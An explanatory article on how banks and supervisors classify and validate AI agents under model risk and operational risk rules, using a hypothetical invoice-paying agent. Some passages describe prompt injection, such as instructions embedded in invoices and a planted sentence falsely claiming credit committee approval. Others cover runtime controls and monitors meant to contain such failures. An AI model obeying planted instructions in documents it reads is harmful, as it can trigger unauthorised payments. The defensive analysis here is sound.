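# Are failures of AI agents model risk or operational risk? How financial supervisors classify them

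## What are model risk and operational risk, and why are AI agents hard to place?

Model risk and operational risk are two of the categories banks use for things that can go wrong in their business. Model risk is the possibility of harm from decisions based on a wrong or misused model, where a model is a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates. Operational risk is the risk of loss from failures in a bank's own processes, people and systems, or from outside events such as fraud and floods. AI agents are systems built on an AI model that choose their own steps and take actions, such as making payments. Banks settled on both categories before they had AI agents, and an agent's failure can look like either kind of risk.

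The categories matter because supervisors use them. A supervisor is a public authority that examines banks and can order them to change how they run. Supervisors in the United States include the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of central banks and supervisors, writes standards that its members put into their own rules. Many of those standards concern capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. A bank must hold a minimum amount of capital against credit risk (borrowers fail to repay), market risk (prices move) and operational risk.

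A risk taxonomy is the agreed list of such categories, with definitions. It lets a bank add up similar failures from different departments and make sure that somebody is responsible for each kind. The Basel Committee's *Operational risk* (2026), a chapter of principles for banks, says that an inconsistent taxonomy makes a bank more likely to overlook a risk or leave nobody responsible for it. Michael Hsu, who headed the OCC as acting comptroller from 2021 to 2025, gave two examples of misleading categories in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025). Before the 2008 crisis, markets and regulators for a time treated everything rated AAA, the top credit rating, as equally safe, from company debt to securities built from layers of mortgage debt. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the usual deposit categories (retail or wholesale, core or non-core) did not single out the uninsured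 depositors, who were the ones who ran on the bank. Neither case involved AI, and Hsu cites no bank that lost money by misclassifying an AI system. The cases support a more modest worry, that a category that seems close enough at first can hide a growing risk until the damage is done.

### Two ordinary failures

Suppose a bank's model estimates that a certain kind of borrower has a 1% chance of defaulting in a given year, when the true figure is 3%. If the bank expects to lose 40% of a €100,000 loan when the borrower defaults, the model implies an expected loss of €400 a year, but the true expected loss is €1,200. The bank therefore undercharges by €800 a year on each loan, or €8 million a year across 10,000 such loans. This is model risk, because the shortfall comes from relying on a wrong estimate, not from a typing error or a computer failure.

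An accurate model can do the same damage if a bank misapplies it, for example by using a model of household mortgages to price loans to restaurants. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which US agencies issued jointly in April 2026, covers such misuse.

Suppose a clerk sends a supplier €30,000, the screen freezes, and the clerk presses the button again, so the supplier receives €60,000. The mistake involved no estimate and falls under operational risk, which also covers legal costs but excludes damage to a bank's reputation.

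### What an agent adds to a model

A bank might give an AI agent the job of paying its suppliers. Invoices for cleaning, rent and software licences arrive by email in many different layouts. The agent opens each one, finds the supplier, amount, account number and due date, and looks for a matching order in the bank's records. It then instructs the payment system to pay, writes to the supplier with a question, or passes the invoice to a member of staff. The bank pays an outside company for access to the underlying AI model, a large language model trained on vast amounts of text to interpret and produce language.

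This agent calculates estimates when it reads an amount off a scanned page or judges whether an invoice matches an order or duplicates one from last month. A tester could score these estimates against known answers. The agent also acts through tools, which are connections to other programs that the AI model can trigger. When it instructs a payment, alters a record in the ledger or emails a supplier, it changes something outside itself, and correcting the estimate afterwards does not recover money already paid.

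Planning falls between the two, and the usual division helps least here. The agent chooses which step comes next. It may check for an earlier payment before it pays, or it may skip the check because the invoice looks routine. If it skips the check and pays a bill twice, it may still have read every figure correctly, and the payment system may have carried out every instruction correctly. The fault is in the sequence of steps, so neither a table of reading errors nor a log of system outages would show it.

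AI agents also leave less time between an estimate and its consequences. Model risk, as the Federal Reserve defines it, arises from decisions that people or processes make based on a model's output, so someone usually has a chance to object. In the loan example, a credit officer might notice that the rate looks low. But if the agent misreads €4,800 as €48,000 and pays, it overpays by €43,200 within seconds. The error is both the wrong estimate that a model specialist would see and the wrong payment that an operations specialist would see.

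How much harm such an error can do depends on the agent's delegated authority, meaning the actions, amounts and systems the bank lets it use without asking first. Our agent might have permission to pay up to €50,000 per invoice, from one account, to suppliers already on an approved list, but not to add a supplier or change an account number. The misreading above falls within those limits, so nothing stops it. The Federal Reserve ties the size of model risk to factors such as a model's complexity, its assumptions and the weight of its output in business decisions, which are different from its authority to act. In its November 2026 examiner framework, the OCC (2026) says that a simple rule-following agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. (The OCC writes of "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies have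 used since autumn 2026 for what they earlier called artificial intelligence, whatever a system's capabilities.) According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, a bank may write down what an agent is for, what it is not for, which data and systems it may reach, which actions it may take and when a person must step in.

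Two further features make agents hard to place. One is that the same agent can behave differently from one month to the next. Sharma (2026), a model risk manager at Citigroup, warns in *SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI* that systems which adapt to data, context and interaction can change materially between formal reviews without anyone redeveloping them. SR 11-7 is the US guidance that the April 2026 text revised. The invoice agent's behaviour might change because a supplier adopts a new layout, or because of an attack. Hsu points out that attackers can embed instructions in documents that an AI system reads, and the bank receives invoices from strangers who expect the agent to read them.

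The other feature is the outside supplier. If the company that runs the AI model replaces it with a newer version, the bank's agent changes even though the bank has done nothing. Banks have bought models and software from vendors for decades, and the Federal Reserve already warns that a vendor may withhold the underlying code and data. Hsu claims that reliance on a few AI companies is now closer in scale to reliance on the large cloud computing firms than to an ordinary software contract. Sharma adds that when many banks depend on the same few providers, their failures may happen at the same time, and any single bank's controls do less good.

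### What follows from the label

The label first decides which department owns the system. According to the Systemic Risk Centre essay, banks use model risk management for calculations, procedures overseen by the IT department for software that carries out tasks, and third-party risk management for purchased services. The invoice agent calculates, carries out tasks and comes from a supplier, so three departments could claim it, or each could assume that another has it. Hsu thinks that choosing only one framework would be a mistake, because the other risks would go unattended. Applying all three could also be a mistake if none of them deals with what is new about the system.

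Banks usually manage operational risk through three lines of defence. The business unit that runs a process owns its risks, an independent risk function challenges the unit's assessment, and internal audit checks both. For the invoice agent, the first line would presumably be the accounts department, which knows invoices well but may know very little about language models. If the agent is treated as a model risk, the challenge comes from modelling experts with enough independence and standing to force a change. European rules on operational risk management are still changing. In August 2026 the European Banking Authority, which drafts technical rules for EU banks, opened a consultation on standards that would clarify the duties of the independent operational risk function, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA consults on RTS on operational risk management framework* (2026).

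The classification also determines how a bank tests the agent. As a model, the agent would face validation, which checks whether a model performs as intended and where its limits lie. Validators would examine its design, compare its readings of sample invoices with their true contents, and monitor its error rate after launch. As an operational process, it would face controls of the kind the Basel Committee lists for any bank activity, such as approval limits, restricted access to assets and records, regular reconciliation of accounts, and a separation of duties so that no single party both prepares and releases a sensitive transaction. An agent that reads 99.5% of invoices correctly might pass validation comfortably and still be risky to connect to a payment system with no second approval, while a less accurate agent might do little harm if a person releases every payment.

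The tests also differ in force. US supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the model risk guidance, but they may act against unsafe practices or breaches of law that result from poor management of model risk. The guidance also excludes AI agents from its scope. A US bank that classifies its invoice agent under model risk is therefore applying a method outside its stated scope, and no supervisor has told the bank that the method fits.

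When an operational failure costs a bank money, the bank may have to enter it in its loss data as a loss event. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, the standard that sets the capital requirement, puts the minimum loss for an event to count at €20,000, after subtracting money the bank has recovered. The €43,200 overpayment would qualify if the supplier kept it. If the supplier returned it, the net loss would be zero and the event would not count. A misreading that a clerk catches before payment costs nothing and would not count either, though many banks keep a separate record of such near misses. A validator would care about all of these cases equally, since the agent made the same mistake each time.

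Whether the loss can affect capital depends on the country. The Basel formula starts from a business indicator, a measure of a bank's volume of business drawn from its accounts, and takes 12% of the first €1 billion, 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above. The result is the business indicator component, or BIC. For larger banks the formula then multiplies the BIC by a factor that reflects past losses:

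ILM = ln(e − 1 + (LC ÷ BIC)^0.8)

ILM is the internal loss multiplier, and LC, the loss component, is 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over ten years. A bank with a business indicator of €5 billion has a BIC of €120 million plus €600 million, or €720 million. If its losses have averaged €48 million a year, LC is also €720 million, the multiplier is exactly 1, and the capital requirement is €720 million. If the invoice agent then pays a fraudster a total of €10 million over many invoices with one common cause, and the bank never recovers the money, the ten-year average rises by €1 million and LC by €15 million. The multiplier rises to about 1.006, and the bank must hold roughly €4.4 million more capital for as long as the loss stays in the ten-year window.

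National supervisors may switch this mechanism off by fixing the multiplier at 1. The EU has done so, and capital there follows the business indicator component, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing the CRR with regard to RTS* (2026). EU banks with a business indicator above €750 million must still keep ten years of loss data, according to the text of a European Banking Authority report on RegAlert. Canada counts past losses above 30,000 Canadian dollars, according to the *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* from ORX, an association that collects operational loss data. A €10 million loss caused by the same agent could therefore raise the capital requirement of a bank in Toronto but not that of a bank in Frankfurt. Even with the multiplier fixed, a very large operational loss can raise the business indicator under the Basel definitions, because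 such losses are among the expenses that feed it, but only when those expenses exceed the corresponding income.

Model risk and operational risk can overlap. The Basel Committee's list of operational losses includes "model errors", under product flaws, and "model / system misoperation", under failures in processing transactions. Its principles allow banks to flag operational exposures that are partly or wholly model risk. In the EU such flags are compulsory. A bank must add attributes such as model risk or ICT risk (risk from information and communication technology) to each loss event where they apply, according to A&O Shearman's *EC adopts Delegated Regulation on RTS on operational risk requirements under CRR*. The regulation came into force on 23 September 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Final technical standards on operational risk calculation and reporting under CRR3* (2026). A bank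 in Frankfurt could record the invoice agent's overpayment once, as a processing failure, and also mark it as model risk. Because the mark describes a loss that has already happened, the bank must still decide separately which department should test the agent beforehand, and how.

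## Does an AI agent count as a model, and can model validation test it?

Parts of an AI agent count as a model under the US guidance, but the agent as a whole fits the definition badly. US supervisors defined "model" in their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, and again in SR 26-2, which replaced it on 17 April 2026, according to the cover letter of the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Most proposals for validating agents still use the vocabulary of SR 11-7. The two definitions differ by only a few words, some of which matter for agents.

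### The invoice agent against the definitions

In 2011 the Federal Reserve defined a model as a quantitative method or system that draws on theories from statistics, economics, finance or mathematics to produce "quantitative estimates" from input data. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another US bank supervisor, used the same definition in its own version of the guidance. That version divides a model into a part that takes in data and assumptions, a part that calculates, and a part that turns the estimates into information a business can use. The 2026 definition is narrower. A model must now be "complex", mathematical theories are no longer listed, and the Federal Reserve excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

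The amounts the invoice agent reads and its scores for likely duplicates easily meet this test, because the 2011 text allows non-numerical inputs as long as the output is numerical.

Using a large language model doesn't seem to make everything the agent does a quantitative estimate. One could argue otherwise, because the model calculates a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. But the bank uses the resulting output, not the probabilities. An email asking a supplier for a missing order number is not an estimate, and neither is the choice to pay now instead of first checking for an earlier payment, or the payment instruction itself. The payment software that receives the instruction follows fixed rules, so the 2026 definition excludes it. The agent therefore has a model at one end and ordinary software at the other, and neither description suits the choices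 in between.

The 2011 guidance describes model risk as coming from "decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs and reports", but no separate decision follows the invoice agent's output. The 2026 wording covers financial harm connected with a model and adds that such harm "may result from decisions made based on model output". The word "may" allows for harm without a separate decision, so an agent fits the newer text better in this respect.

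The 2026 definition covers fewer kinds of harm, though. The 2011 guidance listed financial loss, poor business decisions and damage to a bank's reputation, while the 2026 definition mentions only "adverse financial consequences". An overpayment of €43,200 qualifies under both. If the agent instead emails one supplier's bank details to another supplier, who tells everyone but steals nothing, the damage to the bank's reputation could make this model risk under the 2011 definition. Under the 2026 definition it probably is not model risk unless a fine or a claim follows, although the introduction to the 2026 guidance mentions "other types of risk events", so a bank could argue for a wider reading. The narrowing is consistent with the Federal Reserve's announcement in June 2025 that its bank examinations would no longer cover reputational risk.

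Sharma, the Citigroup model risk manager, warned in February 2026 that the 2011 definition might already be too narrow for systems that start actions themselves. Two months later, the supervisors narrowed it and excluded agents from the guidance in a footnote. The 2011 guidance had encouraged rigorous controls even for approaches outside its definition. A bank can still validate an agent, so the practical question is whether validation would find the agent's faults.

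### What validation counts as a failure

A validator compares a model's performance with an agreed range, and a model can fail this test without anyone losing money. Under the 2011 guidance, banks set thresholds for acceptable error and redevelop a model whose results consistently fall outside them. Under the 2026 guidance, a bank considers adjusting or redeveloping a model when its performance "deviates meaningfully from expectations".

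Suppose the bank accepts that its agent will misread 0.5% of invoice amounts. The agent fails the test if it misreads 0.8%, even if a clerk catches every mistake before payment, and passes if it misreads 0.4%, even if one of those mistakes costs the bank €43,200. The 2011 guidance states this principle when it discusses back-testing, the comparison of forecasts with what later happened: "The purpose is to test the model, not individual forecast values."

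This approach suits loan pricing, where the bank overcharges some borrowers and undercharges others, and the errors partly cancel. Payment errors cancel less well, because an underpaid supplier will complain while an overpaid one may keep quiet. A sensible range for the invoice agent would therefore have to limit the size and direction of errors as well as their number, and neither guidance prevents a bank from setting such a range.

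### Conceptual soundness

Validation begins with a model's design. In 2011 supervisors expected evidence for the model's theory, variables and data. According to the 2026 guidance, it may be more practical to compare some models with other models, or to measure how far people can interpret their outputs. That helps with a language model, because a bank cannot derive its behaviour from a theory of the task, such as handling invoices.

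A validator could use ordinary review methods to check the invoice agent's written purpose, the bank's instructions to it, the tools it can use, its payment limits and the order in which its designers expect it to work. The validator would probably lack the usual evidence about the language model, because the supplier is unlikely to hand over its training data or code. For purchased models that a bank cannot inspect, the 2011 guidance recommended relying more on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis, in which the validator changes the inputs slightly and checks that the outputs do not change a lot.

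Sensitivity analysis works on agents, and it finds problems. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general office-style tasks and 26 simulated customer service tasks. They gave each agent five rewordings of every task, and in separate runs they made its tools fail 20% of the time. Most of the agents coped well with broken tools. Many did worse when only the wording changed, although the newest models were somewhat better. A validator could test the invoice agent in the same way by reordering the fields on an invoice, changing the date format or rephrasing the bank's instructions, then checking whether it still pays the same amount to the same account.

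### Outcomes analysis

Outcomes analysis compares what a model produced with what turned out to be true. It works for the agent's readings of invoices, since people can check 5,000 of them by hand and count the mistakes. It also works for completed payments, if the bank runs the agent on a copy of its payment system.

An AI agent can make a correct payment even if it follows the wrong steps. If it skips the duplicate check on an invoice that happens not to be a duplicate, it still pays the right amount and gets full marks on a test that scores only the result. The validator has to score the steps as well, so the bank must first write down which sequences of steps are acceptable. Most credit models do not need this because they have no such steps to score.

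Testing is also harder because an agent may do the same task differently each time. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times and scored consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, while one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. They found low scores across all the models, and over 24 months of releases overall reliability improved much less than accuracy. In the customer service tasks, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, though the newest models committed far fewer violations overall. Because an AI judge identified these violations and there were only 26 tasks, the ranking of violations is more trustworthy than any exact rate.

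Newer models show the same gap. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) ran coding agents five times on each of a set of difficult programming tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once but only 9 on all five attempts, while GPT-6 Astra solved 36 at least once and 15 every time. On these figures, a programmer who can check several attempts and keep the best would prefer Claude Opus 5.5, but a bank that sends each payment once would prefer GPT-6 Astra, even though it got full marks on slightly fewer runs overall (23.4% against 26.6%). Paying invoices is much easier than these tasks, so the solve rates do not carry over to it. However, *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) found uneven reliability even on elementary questions, and warns that a basic slip in perception or procedure can make later tasks that depend on it fail.

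Smaller models are sometimes more consistent than larger ones. In *LLM Output Drift* (2025), a test of 480 runs on financial tasks, two small models gave identical answers every time at the most deterministic settings, while a model with 120 billion parameters had only 12.5% consistency. Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. A consistent model can still make the same mistake every time, but validators find such a mistake more easily than one that appears only in some runs.

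### How much testing is enough?

An agent's errors accumulate over the steps of a task. Suppose it makes an error on 1% of steps, and suppose the errors are independent, so that an error at one step makes an error at any other neither more nor less likely. The chance that a 50-step task contains no error is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.605

If 99% of individual steps are correct, about 61% of 50-step tasks are free of error. Raising that share to 99% would require cutting the error rate per step from 1% to about 0.02%.

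The 61% figure depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. If they cluster, for example because a badly scanned invoice confuses the agent at every step, a few tasks contain most of the errors and the rest are clean. With the same 1% average error rate, the share of clean tasks could be as high as 99%, and it would be 50% if each faulty task contained exactly one error. An agent may also notice and repair a mistake, and some mistakes do no harm. So 61% illustrates how quickly small errors add up, but it is not a forecast for any real agent.

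Testing for rare failures runs into a different limit. Suppose the bank runs the agent 3,000 times and sees no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, and the runs are independent and resemble real use, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^3000. The largest p that would still give a clean record at least 5% of the time solves

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%

If an agent completes about 3,000 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still nearly one in 1,000. A bank whose agents take 100,000 actions a day could therefore see up to about 100 failures a day after a flawless test. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the bank would need about 300,000 clean runs.

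If the 3,000 runs consist of 300 different invoices processed ten times each, and whether the agent fails depends entirely on the invoice, the bank has really tested only 300 cases. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises to about 1%, and the possible failures rise to about 1,000 a day. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates the variation between tasks from the variation between repeated attempts at one task. It therefore makes sense for a validator to use most test runs on new invoices, with enough repeats to measure consistency. However many runs there are, they can't cover an invoice that a fraudster designs after the test.

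Validation is still worth doing, and model validators have always worked with samples and confidence intervals. But many people would be satisfied by 3,000 test runs without a failure, which may be far too few for an agent that makes a high volume of payments.

### Ongoing monitoring and undetected updates

After launch, validators check that a model still performs as it did. The 2011 guidance called for a review at least once a year and for fresh validation after any material change. The 2026 guidance sets no minimum interval and bases frequency on the model, the data and what is at stake. A yearly review of the invoice agent would come after tens of thousands of payments, so the bank would need continuous figures on error rates, payments stopped by clerks and cases sent to a person. The 2011 advice to study overrides, cases where staff reject a model's output, also applies to the agent.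 If clerks repeatedly correct one supplier's invoices, the agent is mishandling that supplier's invoices.

Monitoring fails when the bank does not know that the model has changed. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were supposed to let only approved people change a model's code and to log every change. When a language model runs on a supplier's computers, the bank does not control who changes it or whether the changes are logged.

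Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how often providers change models without disclosing it. They sent the letter "x" to 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to its first output token. Because these probabilities normally vary slightly, the researchers flagged only shifts far outside a service's usual range. They found 37 suspected undisclosed changes at seven of the ten providers, or 0.86 per service per year. Of these, 34 involved open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and host. They found none in 19 services from OpenAI, and they did not test Anthropic or Google. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

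The test can detect a single step of further training, so some of the 37 changes may have made no practical difference. It also cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and it works only where the provider reveals the probabilities, as 23% of the reachable services on one large marketplace did. But it costs about $0.14 a year per model, so a bank could run it as an alarm and repeat its invoice tests whenever the alarm goes off.

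Contracts and version numbers give a validator only partial assurance about which model an agent is using. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) reviewed the public documents and services of nine AI companies. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, and five documented that customers can choose a fixed version. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one in its published safety tests. One person did the scoring, using only public information, and a large bank may be able to negotiate better terms. A model can also change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. The same model can behave differently depending on who hosts it. Microsoft's Azure, for example, runs OpenAI models with default content filters that OpenAI's own service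 does not apply. A validator should therefore test the agent on the service that the bank will use.

Several writers would replace annual reviews with reviews triggered by specific changes. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) argues that a bank should approve an agent again whenever the supplier updates the model, the bank changes the workflow, or a connected system changes what the agent can do. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic gates that test an updated model and block it if it falls below the bank's standards, but its best-known evidence is weak. It claims that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023 without a new version, whereas Chauvin and colleagues point out that the original study openly compared different versions. Triggers are still a clear improvement on an annual review, but a trigger for supplier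 updates works only if the bank learns of the update.

### Effective challenge and the model inventory

The 2011 guidance uses the term "effective challenge" for criticism of a model by independent experts with the standing to force a change. This carries over to agents better than any test does because it depends on people. The guidance lets control staff restrict how a bank uses a model. They could cut the invoice agent's limit from €50,000 to €5,000 per payment, which would reduce the damage from a misreading even if nobody understands why it happens. The reviewers would need to know both language models and payment controls, and a bank may have few such people.

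Challenge of this kind takes place before launch and at reviews, so it cannot catch an individual bad payment. Szpruch, Sudjianto and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Runtime Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Services*, doubt that having a person review every payment works at scale. Agents work faster than people can review, reviewers usually see a summary rather than every step, and long workflows contain more detail than anyone can reliably check. Szpruch and colleagues are equally sceptical of using a second language model to check the agent's work, because it judges whether an answer looks plausible and may accept the same well-written mistake. For a small accounts department that processes 40 invoices a day, human approval may still be the best control available.

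The model inventory is the bank's list of its models. The 2011 guidance suggested recording each model's purpose, inputs, outputs, restrictions, components, last update and responsible staff. An agent's entry needs all of this, plus its tools, spending limits, instructions and the exact version of the language model. Without the tools and limits, the inventory would list an agent that drafts emails and an agent that sends payments as two uses of one model.

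*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) keeps every stage of the model risk life cycle but adapts them to agents. Its register ranks agents by their autonomy, how easily the bank can reverse their actions, and how far one failure can spread. It also treats agents built on the same language model as if they would all fail together, which is stricter than the usual portfolio assumption that some things go wrong while others go right. Treating them this way seems too strict for ordinary errors, since an invoice agent and a complaints agent process different documents. It is more plausible when their shared supplier releases a faulty update.

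### Splitting workflows into capabilities

Szpruch and colleagues have written the most detailed plan for extending validation to agents. Two of the four authors work at universities, one at a consultancy and one independently, and heads of model risk at banks including HSBC, US Bank and Truist reviewed drafts. The paper is dated 13 April 2026, four days before SR 26-2 appeared, and treats the 2011 requirements as binding on agents. A US bank would now be adopting the plan by choice.

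They start from the premise that a bank cannot validate every agent from scratch, and cannot usefully validate a language model without knowing what it will do. They therefore validate capabilities, which fall between the two. A capability is an AI component that carries out a clearly bounded set of actions. It comes with the tools it may use, the rules it must obey, and the evidence the bank needs before trusting it. The invoice agent might have four capabilities: reading an invoice, matching it against orders and earlier payments, writing to suppliers, and paying.

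The bank then specifies the order in which the agent may use its capabilities. Formally, the workflow is a set of states S, a set of actions Π, and a function δ that gives the next state for each permitted pair of state and action. In state s₁ the agent has read the invoice, and in state s₂ it has also searched for earlier payments. The bank defines "pay" as an action from s₂ but not from s₁, so an agent that plans to skip the search cannot pay. Ordinary code enforces this rule, and the language model cannot override it. The rule addresses skipped steps, which a table of reading errors would miss.

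The paper's worked example is an agent that drafts a memo on a company's loan application. The agent double-counts earnings and reports that they cover the company's debt costs 2.82 times, when the true figure is 1.82. The memo reads well, and a second language model would probably approve it. In the paper's design, a plain calculator recomputes the ratio, finds the mismatch and sends the case to a person. In another scenario, a document contains a planted sentence claiming that the credit committee has approved the memo's release. The agent may treat the claim as true, but the memo is not released because that requires an approval record in the bank's own system.

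During use, the system logs each step, and validators monitor the agent's routes and error rate. If the agent starts to take shorter routes more often or give up less often, they investigate, even if no run has broken a rule. Among runs that end without returning an answer, the paper distinguishes those in which the agent found an answer but could not confirm it from those in which it ran out of permitted steps before finding one. For the invoice agent, a rise in unconfirmed answers might point to a new invoice layout, and a rise in abandoned runs to a broken connection with the order records.

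How strict the controls are depends on what the agent may do and how bad a failure would be, with adjustments for its autonomy, its exposure to outside inputs and how easily the bank could recover. Drafting aids fall in the lowest of four tiers. Autonomous transactions fall in the highest, where the agent may do only what the bank has expressly permitted and needs separate approval for critical actions. An agent that pays up to €50,000 without approval would probably be in the highest tier, and the controls there might remove much of the reason for having it.

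### Pooled evidence and its weak points

Pooled evidence is the part of the plan most relevant to the arithmetic above. If five workflows use the same reading capability, the bank can combine their test results. If each workflow contributes 3,000 clean runs, the total of 15,000 lowers the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.02%. At 100,000 actions a day, that is a drop from 100 possible failures to 20. This holds only if the capability fails equally often in every workflow. Reading typed forms from a government office is easier than reading a photograph of a plumber's invoice, so 12,000 clean runs on the forms are little evidence of how often it misreads such photographs. Szpruch and colleagues accept that the same capability may need tighter thresholds and controls in one use than in another, but they give no rule for deciding when two uses are alike enough to pool.

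The paper uses illustrations and contains no test results, and the *Model Risk Management for Agentic AI* companion page offers a demonstration for teaching purposes. Neither shows that a bank using the method has fewer failures or validates agents more cheaply. The claims about scale and cost need evidence, but the blocked payment in the example is convincing without an experiment, because code that has no "pay" action from a given state cannot pay from that state.

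The paper itself lists some weaknesses. Gaps in the logs undermine both the controls and any later investigation, badly chosen thresholds cause delays without improving safety, and capabilities that work alone may interact badly. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) also gives failures that emerge across validated components as one reason existing frameworks do not work for agents, and the title of *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) describes a similar problem with fairness.

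This could happen to the invoice agent. Suppose its reading capability can consult the original order when an amount is blurred. Tested alone, it scores very well because the order is usually right. The matching capability, which compares the amount on the invoice with the amount on the order, also scores very well alone. But when the two are combined, the reader copies the amount from the order, the matcher compares the order with itself, and every blurred invoice passes. Only a test of the whole workflow, using invoices made to differ from their orders, would find the fault. Szpruch and colleagues include a test of the combined workflow before launch, so their plan could catch this, but the more a bank relies on that test, the less work it saves by pooling.

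Others have also moved towards checking agents as they act. *MI9*, by Wang, Singhal and colleagues, proposes a system that monitors and authorises agents' actions at banks in real time. The Monetary Authority of Singapore has published an industry white paper on run-time controls, according to A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control*. IBM, which sells technology to banks, proposes in its handbook *Governing Agentic AI in Financial Institutions* to keep model risk management but run it continuously alongside operational risk management.

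Without such checks, a validator needs evidence that the agent almost never tries to pay twice. With them in place, the validator needs evidence that the check works when the agent does try, which is easier to test because the check is ordinary software. The bank should still count the attempts, because an agent that tries to pay twice 200 times in a month may also be failing at tasks that no check covers, even if the software blocks every attempt and no money is lost.

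## How do operational loss databases define and count a failure?

An operational loss database records a failure only if it costs the bank money. A validator would have to explain each of the invoice agent's 200 blocked attempts to pay twice, but the bank would record none of them in its loss database. If one duplicate payment goes through and the supplier keeps €43,200, the bank makes one entry with an amount, several dates and one event type. Supervisors set most of the rules for these entries long before banks had AI agents, although the EU added a sentence about AI in 2026.

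### The Basel definition

The Basel Committee's rulebook (BIS, 2023) defines operational risk as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems" or from outside events. The definition includes legal risk but excludes strategic and reputational risk.

Strategic risk comes from poor business choices. If a bank replaces its telephone staff with an AI agent that works as planned, and customers leave because they preferred talking to people, the lost business is strategic. The bank records no operational loss because nothing failed. If the agent insults customers and newspapers report it, the harm to the bank's name is reputational and also stays out of the database, but the bank does record any compensation it pays to those customers.

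Basel-based rules sort the remaining losses into seven event types. The right-hand column shows how many subcategories the EU now uses within each.

| Event type | What it covers | EU Level 2 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | Theft or deception in which someone inside the bank takes part | 3 |
| External fraud | Theft or deception by outsiders alone, including data theft | 4 |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | Breaches of employment, health or safety law, and discrimination against staff | 2 |
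| Clients, products and business practices | Failures of duty to clients, unlawful business conduct and flawed products | 8 |
| Damage to physical assets | Natural disasters, accidents, riots, terrorism and war | 2 |
| Business disruption and system failures | Breakdowns of IT and utilities, or the absence of staff or workplaces | 2 |
| Execution, delivery and process management | Failed transactions, poor data management, and losses from dealings with suppliers and trading partners | 5 |

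Apart from the split between internal and external fraud, these event types mostly describe what happened rather than why. A payment to the wrong account counts as a failed transaction whether the clerk was tired, badly trained or misled by a confusing screen.

### The EU taxonomy of 2026

EU banks have used a more detailed version of the list since 23 September 2026. The European Commission adopted it on 28 May as Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1167, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 3 September, according to A&O Shearman. The European Banking Authority drafted this version and described it as a significant update that matches the definitions in the Digital Operational Resilience Act, the EU's law on IT risk in finance (EBA, 2025).

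Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), a bank places each loss event in one of seven Level 1 types and one of 26 Level 2 categories. When an event fits several, the bank picks the most relevant. For example, a fire that destroys a computer centre and stops payments for a day is both damage to physical assets and a system failure, but the bank must choose one. This prevents double counting when a supervisor adds up the losses, but the chosen category shows only part of what happened.

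The Commission deliberately left out an "other" category, so banks must file every loss that an AI agent causes under a category designed for other kinds of loss. A new kind of failure will therefore not show up in EU data as a rise in unclassified losses. The two categories closest to "other" are one for legal breaches that no other category covers and a broad one for failures to carry out transactions "or other processes" correctly.

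Fifteen attributes recover some of the lost detail. Eleven describe a kind of risk, such as model risk, third-party risk, or ICT risk with or without a cyber-attack. The other four describe the part of the business where the loss arose, and each event needs at least one of those four. If a loss involves an outside supplier of IT services, the bank should add both the ICT and the third-party attribute. That would probably apply to a loss caused by a fault in a rented language model.

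None of the 15 attributes is for AI, although experts expect these extra labels to help banks track risks such as AI, according to WatersTechnology's *New EBA taxonomy could help integrate emerging op risks*. A supervisor looking for AI losses would have to search for combinations that might indicate AI, such as ICT risk with third-party risk, and then read each event's description, because an ordinary cloud outage produces the same combination.

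### The sentence about AI

AI appears in the taxonomy only in category 4.8, "Model methodology", which falls under clients, products and business practices. The category covers losses from errors in the model itself, such as a faulty design, formula or assumption. The Commission added that "where Artificial Intelligence (AI) systems are components of the model", a mistake caused by the AI "could fall under the scope of model risk".

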